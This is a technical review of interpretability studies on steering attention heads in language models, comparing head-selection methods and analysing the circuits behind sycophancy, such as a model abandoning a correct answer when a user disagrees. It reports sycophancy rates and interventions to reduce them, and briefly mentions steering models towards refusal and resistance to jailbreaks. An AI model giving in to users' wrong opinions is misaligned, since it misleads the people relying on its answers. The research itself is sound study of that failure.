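Knockouts have the lowest overall average, but with difference in means they beat both probes and random heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues write that knockouts are significantly worse than both baselines, although they tested only whether knockouts were better. Against random heads, the uncorrected p-value was 0.21, which is no evidence that knockouts are worse.

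There are several exceptions to the overall ranking:

| Model, behaviour and steering method | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, verse, mean steering | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SOLAR, verse, mean steering | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| SOLAR, sycophancy, mean steering | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| OLMo, refusal, difference in means | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
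| OLMo, refusal, ReFT | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, verse, ReFT | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The largest exceptions involve verse and mean steering. This may be because the heads that most influence the response also carry information about the question. Overwriting them could then produce a poem on the wrong subject, which would fail the relevance test. Comparing the judge's three scores for these settings would show whether this happened.

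Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also counted how often causal selection was significantly better than a baseline. With three models, three behaviours and two baselines, there are 18 comparisons for each steering method:

| Steering method | Better than probes | Better than random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Mean steering | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 14 of 18 (78%) |
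| ReFT | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 8 of 18 (44%) |

A comparison counts as a win if at least one of the three causal variants is better. Activation patching alone would give the same counts, so allowing any of the three does not inflate them.

They attribute the low count for ReFT to its training, which can compensate for a poor choice of heads. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because random heads would then do well with ReFT, and on average they do worse with it than with difference in means (0.24 against 0.32). The range of steering factors may also contribute. ReFT's best factor was 3 or less for six of the nine combinations of model and behaviour, so a grid that goes up to 10 includes many settings that are too strong for it. For verse on SOLAR, ReFT averaged 0.00 with every head selection, so none could win. At its best settings on Qwen, however, ReFT succeeded on every prompt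 for all three behaviours, using 1 to 4 per cent of the heads.

### The best settings

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also report a success rate of at least 80 per cent when steering at most 5 per cent of heads (80 heads in a model with 1,600), except for refusal on SOLAR. Their list of best settings confirms this for five of the nine combinations of model and behaviour: all three behaviours on Qwen, verse on OLMo and sycophancy on SOLAR. The best result for refusal on SOLAR is 64 per cent.

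For the remaining three combinations, the smallest listed fraction that reaches 80 per cent success is 6 per cent of heads for both refusal and sycophancy on OLMo, and 7 per cent for verse on SOLAR. This doesn't refute the claim, because the list gives the fraction with the highest success, and a smaller one may already have passed 80 per cent. For example, refusal on Qwen with difference in means is listed at 94 per cent success with 9 per cent of heads, but 5 per cent of heads had already reached 90 per cent.

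For verse on OLMo, the entry that supports the claim combines ReFT with heads chosen by knockouts. This makes it weak evidence for patching, especially since random heads did better on average than activation patching there.

The full results for Qwen with difference in means show the effect of causal selection more clearly. The next table gives the best success rate at any steering factor with at most 5 per cent of heads and with at most 10 per cent.

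| Head selection | Refusal, up to 5% | Refusal, up to 10% | Verse, up to 5% | Verse, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Attribution patching | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Knockouts | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Linear probes | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Random | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

(Sycophancy is missing because every selection method reached 1.00 with 5 per cent of heads or fewer.)

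With up to 5 per cent of heads, both kinds of patching do better than random selection, by a wide margin for verse. With up to 10 per cent, random heads do at least as well as patching. So on this model, patching needs fewer heads but does not reach a higher success rate.

The random results are erratic, though. For verse with a steering factor of 10, random selections of 5, 6 and 7 per cent of heads succeeded 0, 98 and 38 per cent of the time. This variation seems to come from making only one draw at each fraction, and averaging over several would give a steadier baseline. Still, the random 6 per cent did better than any set of that size or smaller chosen by patching. This may reflect the redundancy that *Causal Head Gating* found, where several different small sets of heads are each enough for a task.

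Surprisingly, probes did worse than random heads at up to 10 per cent, possibly because they had so little data. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained them on prompts joined to their responses and kept a fifth of these texts for validation. Fifty pairs give 100 texts, so each probe's accuracy would come from 20 texts and could take only 21 values. Among 1,600 heads, many must tie, so the order near the top may be partly arbitrary. A larger dataset might make probes more competitive.

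### The same 50 prompts

For each behaviour, the paper used the same 50 pairs to choose the heads, build the steering vectors, select the best settings and measure success. All the success rates so far are therefore likely to be higher than they would be on new prompts, even ones of the same kind.

The reuse also makes the comparison with random heads slightly unfair, because patching, unlike random selection, can pick heads that happen to suit these 50 prompts. Probes learn from the same prompts, so they share some of this advantage, although patching selects heads by their effect on the responses that steering is meant to produce.

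The p-values also rely on an independence assumption that doesn't hold. Overall, activation patching beats probes with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-43}$ and random heads with one of about $2 \times 10^{-150}$, both from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 3,240 matched settings. The test assumes that the settings are independent, but all the settings for a behaviour use the same 50 prompts. Neighbouring settings also share most of their heads, since the top 5 per cent includes the top 4 per cent. If the prompts happen to favour one method, that chance advantage can appear in hundreds of settings, and the test treats each one as separate evidence.

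A cruder test treats each combination of model and behaviour as one observation. With difference in means, activation patching has a higher average than probes in eight of nine combinations and than random heads in all nine. If each method were equally likely to have the higher average, results at least this good would occur about 2 per cent and 0.2 per cent of the time, respectively. These figures overstate the evidence because the three models share the same prompts, so the observations are not independent. With mean steering, activation patching does better than probes in five combinations, worse in three and the same in one, which is little evidence that either method is better.

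### Success on other datasets

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested steering on held-out prompts, using difference in means and the best causal head selection for each model and behaviour. They drew 100 prompts from another dataset three times. The refusal prompts were the harmless Alpaca instructions, and the verse prompts were story requests from a Reddit creative writing forum. In the sycophancy prompts, an expert gives an opinion about language research and asks for the model's view.

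On new prompts, steering succeeded 40 to 80 per cent of the time for refusal, 20 to 80 per cent for verse, and 10 to 30 per cent for sycophancy, depending on the model. Steering for refusal and verse therefore transferred, at least on some models. Sycophancy had the lowest success rates, although it had been the easiest behaviour to steer on held-in prompts, with 100 per cent success on all three models.

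The perfect held-in score may be poor evidence that the chosen heads have anything specific to do with sycophancy. Steering a random 3 per cent of Qwen's heads also gave 100 per cent success on the haiku prompts. A steered response counts as a success if the judge strongly agrees that it points out more flaws, or offers more suggestions, than the unsteered one, and almost any strong push in the negative direction seems to be enough.

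The vector captures how the heads respond to "hate" instead of "love", so adding it should make the model act as though the user disliked the poem. But an expert's opinion about language research need not express a strong feeling. To respond less sycophantically to such an opinion, the model has to disagree with a claim, and pushing it towards harsher feedback may not make it do that.

Two details of the method may have lowered the score further. The steering vectors are specific to token positions, so a vector built at the word "hate" in one prompt could be applied to an unrelated word in a prompt with a different layout. This could also hurt the results for refusal and verse. For sycophancy, the judge's question about flaws and suggestions suits feedback on a poem much better than a disagreement about research. Some responses marked as failures may have disagreed with the user without listing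 flaws.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report held-out results for causally chosen heads and for global steering, but not for heads chosen by probes or at random. Their experiments therefore show how well causally chosen heads transfer, but not whether they transfer better than heads chosen in other ways, which would have taken three more held-out results per model to establish.

### Does it matter which heads one steers?

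Researchers already had reasons to doubt that finding where a model does something shows where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for factual knowledge in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts the model knew, such as which country a university is in.

They used causal tracing to locate a fact. They added random noise to the subject's name so that the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly. Then they restored the feed-forward activations in a few neighbouring layers to their noise-free values and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. Layers that restore more of this probability presumably carry more of the fact. Separately, they used ROME, an editing method that changes one feed-forward weight matrix, to make the model complete the sentence with a false answer.

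Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects barely predict where edits succeed, although edits should work best at the layers with the largest effects if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

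That comparison is slightly weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME worked more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. They also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, and three other editing methods. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, so tracing had more room to help, but it never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

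They suggest this is because an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing can correctly locate where the model carries a fact without helping to choose where to edit it. They warn that the result may not extend beyond simple facts, feed-forward layers and models of this size. Steering heads differs in all of these respects, and it also changes activations instead of weights.

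Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their results as stronger, and their success with small fractions of heads shows that a causal ranking can be useful. But they compare top-ranked heads with random ones, while Hase and colleagues tested whether edits are more successful where causal effects are larger. The equivalent test would be to steer equal-sized groups of heads from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking and check whether success falls steadily from one group to the next.

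#### Steering every head

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried global steering, which adds an unscaled vector to every attention head. On held-in prompts, it did about as well as steering the selected heads with a scaled vector. With difference in means on Qwen, global steering succeeded on 94 per cent of refusal prompts, 100 per cent of sycophancy prompts and 94 per cent of verse prompts. The best settings for steering fewer than 10 per cent of heads reached 94, 100 and 96 per cent. Global steering could also work on held-out prompts, but its results on both sets varied by model and behaviour.

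Global steering can fail when it is too strong, however. Raising the factor from 1 to 2 left success at 100 per cent for sycophancy and verse but cut it to 6 per cent for refusal, and at a factor of 5 steering almost never succeeded for any behaviour. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call global steering brittle and report that it sometimes makes responses less fluent or less relevant. At a factor of 1, this loss must have been small on Qwen's held-in prompts, since a response counts as a success only if it gets full marks for both fluency and relevance.

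With difference in means, a factor of 1 probably suits global steering because it moves every head by the average amount that the contrasting prompt would have moved it. When only a few per cent of heads are steered, each must be moved further to compensate for the rest. The best factors for this method with few heads were all between 6 and 10, which takes these heads far outside their usual range.

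This may explain an awkward result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used it to check whether steering damages a model's other abilities. Scores fell as they raised the steering factor and the fraction of heads steered, and settings that steered more successfully tended to do more damage. The causal variants that found the smallest sets of heads caused some of the largest losses, while steering every head with a factor of 1 caused very little, the opposite of what one would hope for from precise steering.

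Successful steering could itself cause some of the loss in exam scores, since a model that refuses every request will also refuse exam questions. But global steering with a factor of 1 also succeeded, so this can't be the whole explanation. How strongly each head is steered seems a better explanation. A direct comparison would measure exam scores with sparse and global steering set to be equally successful on the target behaviour.

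Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reply that their targets were simple. Each behaviour depends on a single binary distinction, such as prose or verse, which the model may represent in many places. They expect the choice of heads to matter more for finer distinctions or for several behaviours at once. They did not test this, but it is plausible, because steering every head affects everything those heads do, and steering two behaviours this way could easily cause interference. For the behaviours they did test, someone who only wants to change the model's output could reasonably start with global steering at a factor of 1, which doesn't require ranking the heads.

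#### Learning where to steer

Another approach is to learn the location and the steering vector together. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, did this in the residual stream of one layer instead of in attention heads. In Llama-2-7B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position. They trained a steering vector $v$ along with a mask $m$ that switches each number on or off:

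$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,(m \odot v)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so steering does not change entries where the mask is zero. Training adjusts the vector to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, and a penalty favours masks with fewer nonzero entries.

They report that masked vectors keep 97 to 100 per cent of the effect of an unmasked vector while using only 10 to 30 per cent of the numbers. On a scale from 1 to 4, the masked vectors scored about 2.87 for power-seeking against 2.94 without a mask, and 3.96 for wealth-seeking against 3.98. Masks also improved steering away from wealth-seeking, where lower scores are better, with scores of 1.12 to 1.14 against 1.40 without a mask.

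The masks kept more of the numbers than that summary suggests. Doan and colleagues aimed to switch off 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the numbers, but the trained masks for power-seeking switched off 66, 68 and 68 per cent. All three kept about a third of the numbers, so their similar scores don't show what would happen with a tenth. For hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training), the masks switched off only 55 to 57 per cent. The percentages of the effect kept are also ratios of raw scores, and the lowest possible score is 1, so even a vector that did nothing would appear to keep a good part of the effect.

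They report that the selected 26.7 per cent of numbers account for 94.3 per cent of the change in activations one layer later, and take this as evidence that the masks pick out causes. But the residual stream carries forward whatever a layer adds to it, so if steering changes certain numbers in layer 15, most of the change in layer 16 will be in those same numbers, whether or not they matter for power-seeking.

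A better control would train a new vector with a random mask of the same size. If it steered equally well, which numbers the mask selected would hardly matter. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) made a similar comparison for small units in Google's Gemma2-9B, though without training a new vector. Selection helped there too, but steering random units still scored 79.08, compared with 83.96 for the selected ones.

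### Heads and vectors for one behaviour at a time

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose separate heads and built separate vectors for refusal, sycophancy and verse. Their held-out tests covered transfer to new prompts and, for sycophancy, transfer across forms, but none used one behaviour's heads or vector to steer another.

The missing experiment would be easy to run with the same materials. One could build a verse vector at the heads chosen for refusal and compare its success rate with that of a vector built at the heads chosen for verse. Random heads would be needed as a control, because on the haiku prompts steering a random 3 per cent of heads already succeeded every time. Refusal heads would probably do just as well on the haiku prompts, but that would not be evidence that refusal and sycophancy share a mechanism. Verse would be a more informative target, at least when steering no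 more than 5 per cent of heads, because random selections of that size on Qwen never succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time.

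## Sycophancy heads found by probes and by patching

Factual questions are a stricter test of sycophancy than the haiku prompts, where steering random heads was enough. If a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, steering it towards harsher feedback in general won't restore that answer. Two 2026 studies searched for the attention heads that cause such switches in small open models. One ranked heads by the accuracy of linear probes, and the other used activation patching with an extra control. They also studied different kinds of disagreement, which affects the heads they could find.

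### Ranking heads by probe accuracy

Ranking heads by probe accuracy goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), in which Li, Patel and colleagues tried to make Meta's LLaMA-7B more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and joined each question to true and false answers. For every head, they trained a probe to tell true from false using the head's output at the last token. The best probe was right 83.3 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They settled on the top 48 heads and pushed their outputs in a "truthful" direction at every step of generation. This raised the model's score for answers that were both true and informative from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent, while pushing every head raised it to only 35.4. The probes were less useful for choosing the direction. Steering along the probes' own directions gave 34.8 per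 cent, while the 42.3 came from using the difference between a head's mean outputs for true and false answers. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand the mechanism.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to sycophancy in Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a TruthfulQA question, the user replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answered again. GPT-4o graded both answers. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that became wrong.

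Without steering, 31 per cent of Gemma's answers stayed correct after a challenge and 21 per cent went from right to wrong. The sycophancy rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, was therefore about 40 per cent. Another 36 per cent of answers stayed wrong, and 11 per cent went from wrong to right. A model that never changed its answers would miss those corrections.

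The probes found sycophancy almost everywhere they looked. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15, and one on the feed-forward outputs reached 97.3 per cent around layer 10. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers had accurate probes. Genadi and colleagues then steered along the probe's weight vector $w$, which points towards sycophancy:

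$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A negative steering factor $\alpha$ pushes the model away from sycophancy. The formula follows inference-time intervention, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along the steering direction. The table gives the resulting sycophancy rates on TruthfulQA, in per cent.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
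| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Random direction, feed-forward layers | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction, selected heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, feed-forward layers | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

On Gemma, the most accurate probe was on the residual stream, but steering there did not reduce the model's sycophancy rate. On Llama, the probe directions for the residual stream and the feed-forward layers worked no better than random directions.

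One possible reason is that the probes, if they read activations from the replies, could separate sycophantic replies from the others by wording alone. In one example from Genadi and colleagues, the sycophantic reply opens by telling the user they are "absolutely correct to question me", while the other opens with "I understand your doubt". A direction that separates these openings does not necessarily affect which fact the model then states.

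### How much the steering achieved

On Llama, steering the heads in a random direction cut the sycophancy rate by 9 points, about a third of the 26.7-point cut from steering in the probe directions. The system prompt, which told the model not to agree blindly with incorrect statements, achieved more than half the cut that the probe directions did. Neither baseline helped on Gemma.

The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is the size, Gemma changed 35 of its 86 correct first answers to wrong ones without steering and 31 of 90 with steering, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama changed 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with steering, which would be very unlikely by chance.

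By the same arithmetic, steering does not seem to have merely made the models stubborn. Stubborn models would also have corrected fewer of their own mistakes, but Llama's corrections barely changed, from about 20 to 18, and Gemma's rose from about 19 to 29. Gemma's extra corrections account for more than half of the improvement in its second answers, from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent correct.

Genadi and colleagues also tried their best settings on other questions, from MMLU and from ARC, a set of school science questions. This tests transfer to new prompts, because the user's challenge stays the same and only the questions change. The effects were weaker than on TruthfulQA, except for Gemma on MMLU:

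| Intervention | Gemma, MMLU | Gemma, ARC | Llama, MMLU | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 52.4 | 63.9 | 53.4 |
| System prompt | 52.1 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 53.8 | 52.6 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
| Probe direction, selected heads | 44.4 | 51.5 | 58.8 | 46.7 |

Steering still lowered the rate in all four cases, but by less than one point for Gemma on ARC. For Llama on MMLU, the system prompt did slightly better, and it requires no access to the model's activations.

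These baselines test the direction of the push but not the choice of heads. To test the choice, one would steer along probe directions at randomly chosen heads. An earlier study offers a rough substitute. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, ranked the heads of Llama-2-13B by a form of patching and retrained only the top 64. The share of correct first answers that survived a challenge rose from 18.9 to 86.7 per cent. Retraining 64 random heads instead raised it to 74.1 per cent on average, with more variation between runs. So the choice of heads helped, but most of the gain was available without it. (As with ReFT, the training may have made up for a poor choice of heads.)

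Genadi and colleagues also tried more flexible probes, which were small two-layer neural networks. These probes found a strong signal in more heads, but steering Gemma with them worked less well. The researchers suspect that some of the extra heads only correlate with sycophancy.

### Attention patterns as evidence

To explain why steering their chosen heads worked, Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate. While the model wrote its second answer, the most accurate heads attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, whereas the least accurate spread their attention over the whole dialogue. The researchers suggest that steering stops the model from giving the user's doubt too much weight.

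This explanation is plausible, but the attention patterns can't confirm it. Steering adds a vector to a head's output, which doesn't change that head's own attention in the same layer. Attention can also be a result of the model's decision. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied heads that attend to the letter of a wrong option suggested in the prompt. Even when they removed the suggestion, these heads attended most to that letter in 22 to 47 per cent of the cases where the model was about to choose it anyway, compared with 4 per cent of the cases where it was about to answer correctly. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), removing the head whose attention shifted most under sycophantic personas barely changed the model's outputs.

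### Separating the opinion from the answer

Patching tests causes directly, but a head can score highly without being specific to sycophancy. Suppose a model correctly answers "helium", then switches to "hydrogen" when the user says they believe the answer is hydrogen. A researcher patches one head with its output from the run without the opinion, and the model answers "helium" again. That head may have been carrying the user's opinion, or it may fetch whatever answer the model is about to give, in which case it would take part in every answer, sycophantic or not.

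Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, solved this by adding a third version of each question:

| Run | Options | User's stated opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (B) Hydrogen, (D) Helium | none | D, correct |
| Deceptive | (B) Hydrogen, (D) Helium | "I believe the answer is (B)" | B, wrong |
| Label-swapped | (D) Hydrogen, (B) Helium | none | B, correct |

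The real questions have four options. The model's answer changes from D to B in both the deceptive run and the label-swapped run, but only the deceptive run contains an opinion. If patching in a head's activation from the plain run restores D in both, the head helps retrieve answers in general. If it restores D only in the deceptive run, the head is more likely to carry information about the opinion.

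They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects in MMLU. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, both originally and after every swap of labels or option texts, and changed its answer to match at least one wrong opinion. If several wrong opinions changed the answer, they used the one with the strongest effect. The results therefore cover only questions that the model answers reliably until it is given a wrong opinion.

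Every prompt ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token is the answer's letter. Chen and colleagues patched heads only at the prompt's final position. This avoids generative causal mediation's requirement that the two prompts line up token by token, so one prompt can contain an extra sentence. However, the method misses heads that act at earlier positions, for example by changing how the model represents the options.

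### The normalized logit difference

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the letter the model chose in the plain run minus the logit of the letter it chose in the deceptive run. The effect of patching is then

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{deceptive}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{deceptive}}}$$

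Suppose the correct letter leads by 6 in the plain run and trails by 4 in the deceptive run, so the opinion has moved the difference by 10. If patching a head brings the difference to 1, the score is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1 - (-4)}{6 - (-4)} = \frac{5}{10} = 0.5$$

The patch has undone half of the opinion's effect. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the plain run's difference. The formula for the label-swapped run is the same, with that run replacing the deceptive one.

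The score measures a share of the effect, not whether the answer changes. In this example, any score above 0.4 means the correct letter is ahead again. If the differences had been 1 and −9, the score would have had to exceed 0.9.

### Opinion heads and answer heads

Chen and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time. With the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to a certain layer and a large effect just after it. They define the critical layer, the last before this jump, as the last one where the median score stays below 0.1. Counting from 0, it is layer 16 in Llama (which has 32 layers), 17 in Mistral (32) and 27 in Gemma (42). Any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same three layers.

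A second method, the logit lens, gives a consistent result. It applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. At the critical layer, the correct answer's probability was still 0.23, 0.31 and 0.21 in the three models, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. One layer later, it was above 0.4 in all three.

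With the deceptive run, patching began to have an effect earlier, around layer 12 in Llama. The opinion therefore reaches the final position several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

Chen and colleagues then patched individual heads. After the critical layer, a head's effects in the deceptive and label-swapped runs were strongly correlated (0.85 in Llama). These heads seem to fetch answers whether or not the user has stated an opinion. Before the critical layer, the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads, which they call opinion heads, had large effects only in the deceptive run.

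The low correlation for early heads is weaker evidence than it looks. The critical layer is defined as the point before which label-swap patching has almost no effect, so early heads were bound to have small effects in that run, and small effects rarely correlate strongly with anything. Some of these heads nevertheless have large effects when the prompt contains an opinion, which is more informative than the low correlation.

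Probes gave further evidence of what each group carries. In the deceptive run, probes could read the user's wrong answer from the outputs of opinion heads, but little about the correct one. In the plain run, they could read little about either answer from those heads. From the outputs of answer heads, they could read the correct answer in the plain run and the wrong one in the deceptive run. A researcher who had only trained probes to read the wrong answer in the deceptive run would have found both groups and had no reason to separate them.

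#### What the opinion heads write

Opinion heads might write the wrong answer directly, or they might write something like a pointer that later layers use to look up the answer in the prompt. To find out, Chen and colleagues copied each head's output from one free-form trivia question to an unrelated one and measured whether the first question's wrong answer became more likely. Answer heads had a substantial effect, while opinion heads had only about a fifth as much. This suggests that most of what opinion heads write is a pointer that no longer refers to the same answer in another prompt.

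This could make opinion heads awkward to steer with a difference in means. Averaging over many prompts would mix pointers to different answers, and the resulting vector might retain little except the fact that the user has an opinion. Removing the heads' contribution, or patching in their output from the same question without the opinion, avoids this problem.

### Removing the opinion heads

Chen and colleagues tried both. In Llama, patching four opinion heads together cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 per cent. The share started at 100 because they kept only questions on which the model gave in. The signal was spread over more heads in the other models. Patching ten heads left 18.6 per cent of answers sycophantic in Mistral and 23.0 per cent in Gemma, and patching twenty lowered Gemma's share to 13.1 per cent.

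Knockouts showed a similar difference. The next table lists the largest changes, in percentage points, from knocking out a single opinion head. The largest gain and the largest loss may come from different heads.

| Model | Largest gain in accuracy with the wrong opinion | Largest loss of accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.8 | 5.3 |

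Knocking out several heads together removed most of the sycophancy in Llama, with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. Mistral and Gemma again needed more heads. Chen and colleagues ranked the heads by how accurate the model stayed on both kinds of prompt when each head was knocked out alone. They didn't rank by patching scores because knocking out a head also removes whatever else it does. Their ranking uses the same accuracy measures as the final result, so it may make that result look somewhat better than it is.

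Gupta and colleagues found much smaller effects from removing single heads than Chen and colleagues did. In four of the five models they tested, replacing the best head's output with its average reduced switching to the suggested answer by at most one percentage point more than doing the same to a random head. The method may explain part of the difference, since zeroing a head can disturb later layers in ways that an average output does not. The choice of questions may also contribute, since Chen and colleagues kept only those on which an opinion changed the answer. Removing a group of heads seems a safer basis for steering than removing one.

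### From stated opinions to bare pushback

In the standard test, copying can look like sycophancy. The user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model's reply begins with the same words, so the model could produce "B" by continuing the earlier phrase. Transformers often contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

Chen and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they tested whether Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were induction heads, and none met both of their criteria. Second, they rewrote the opinions to share no content words with the answer, so that the user described hydrogen, for example, as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it. The same heads mostly remained important.

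This is one of several tests of transfer across forms. The table gives the results for early heads in Llama. The first three rows compare each form with the standard test, and the last compares bare pushback with disagreement that names an answer.

| Form of disagreement | Correlation of head effects | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to a free-form question | 0.85 | 8 |
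| Names a wrong option after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes a wrong answer without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" and proposes nothing | 0.27 | 4 |

The heads are largely the same whenever the user indicates a particular answer, but many of them change when the user only expresses doubt. In Llama, the two sets of ten still have four heads in common, far more than the average of about 0.2 expected for two random sets of ten from the 544 heads up to the critical layer.

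Mistral showed the same pattern. Gemma almost never gave in to bare pushback, which left only 12 usable examples, and Chen and colleagues did not analyse its heads in that case.

Some heads in Llama matter only under bare pushback, when the user challenges an answer without naming an alternative. Restoring these heads' output from before the challenge helps bring back the correct answer, but has the opposite effect when the user names an alternative. Probes showed that several of these heads carry information about the correct answer after the challenge. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress that answer, which makes sense because the user has given the model no other answer to promote. But this conclusion relies on probes to identify what information the heads' outputs contain. Measuring whether those outputs lower the correct answer's logit would be a more direct test.

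Their pushback wording is almost identical to the challenge that Genadi and colleagues used, so the heads that Genadi and colleagues steered may belong mostly to the mechanism for doubt. If so, steering them might do little when a user insists on a particular wrong answer. The two papers studied different models, so comparing their lists of heads can't settle this. One could test it by running the steered Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 models on prompts in which the user names a wrong answer.

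Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence that heads found with one form of sycophancy also affect the other. They chose heads using prompts that hint at a wrong option, then patched them in dialogues where the user challenged a correct answer. This reversed 75 per cent of the switches away from the correct answer in Gemma-2-2B and 44 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, while patching random heads reversed at most 3 per cent. However, the dialogues did not test doubt alone, because they included a scripted assistant reply after the challenge, which named another option in about 40 per cent of cases.

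#### Sharing heads without sharing the effect

The tests in the table show that the same heads rank highly in each form, but not that an intervention works equally well in each, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects. The correlation could be 1 even if every head's effect on free-form questions were a tenth of its usual size.

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of patching on free-form questions and found that heads chosen on multiple-choice questions reversed only 15.6 per cent of switches in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The best random sets of heads reversed 7.1 and 5.4 per cent. Gupta and colleagues used different heads and prompts from Chen and colleagues, so the results are compatible, but the high correlation for free-form questions is not enough reason to expect steering to transfer.

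### What the label-swapped run adds

A probe can show that a head's output contains the user's opinion, and ordinary patching can show that the head affects the answer. The label-swapped run can test whether the head affects the answer *because* the user stated an opinion. This matters for steering because knocking out a head that retrieves answers might reduce sycophancy by making the model worse at answering anything, while a head that responds to the user's opinion should be safer to remove.

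Gupta and colleagues found that, in three models, patching eight heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of switches across four kinds of misleading hint, such as a suggested answer or a wrong worked example. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent. One of the most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B is in layer 17, just after the critical layer. The four kinds of hint may share this head simply because they all end with the model retrieving a wrong answer.

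*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) supports this interpretation. It studies models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after reading a misleading passage. In Llama-3, the head with the strongest effect had the same layer and number. The paper found that this head copies whichever option it attends to, and that earlier heads redirect its attention by reading persuasive keywords and changing how the model represents the options. Part of this process happens at the option tokens, so patching only the final position would miss it.

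*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports heads shared by sycophancy and lying. Chen and colleagues think these heads probably reflect truthfulness instead, because the search contrasted correct opinions with incorrect ones.

The label-swapped run controls for fetching an answer, but not for other effects that adding a sentence might have. A prompt in which the user states the *correct* answer would show whether the opinion heads respond to any opinion or only to wrong ones. If they respond to any opinion, removing them would also stop the model from following correct suggestions.

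### What a single token leaves out

Chen and colleagues measured only one token, either the answer's letter or the first token of a free-form answer. The score is clear and there is an objectively correct answer, but the measure ignores the rest of the response. The prompt includes the start of the model's reply, which leaves no room for an apology, an explanation or a suggestion that the user may be mistaken.

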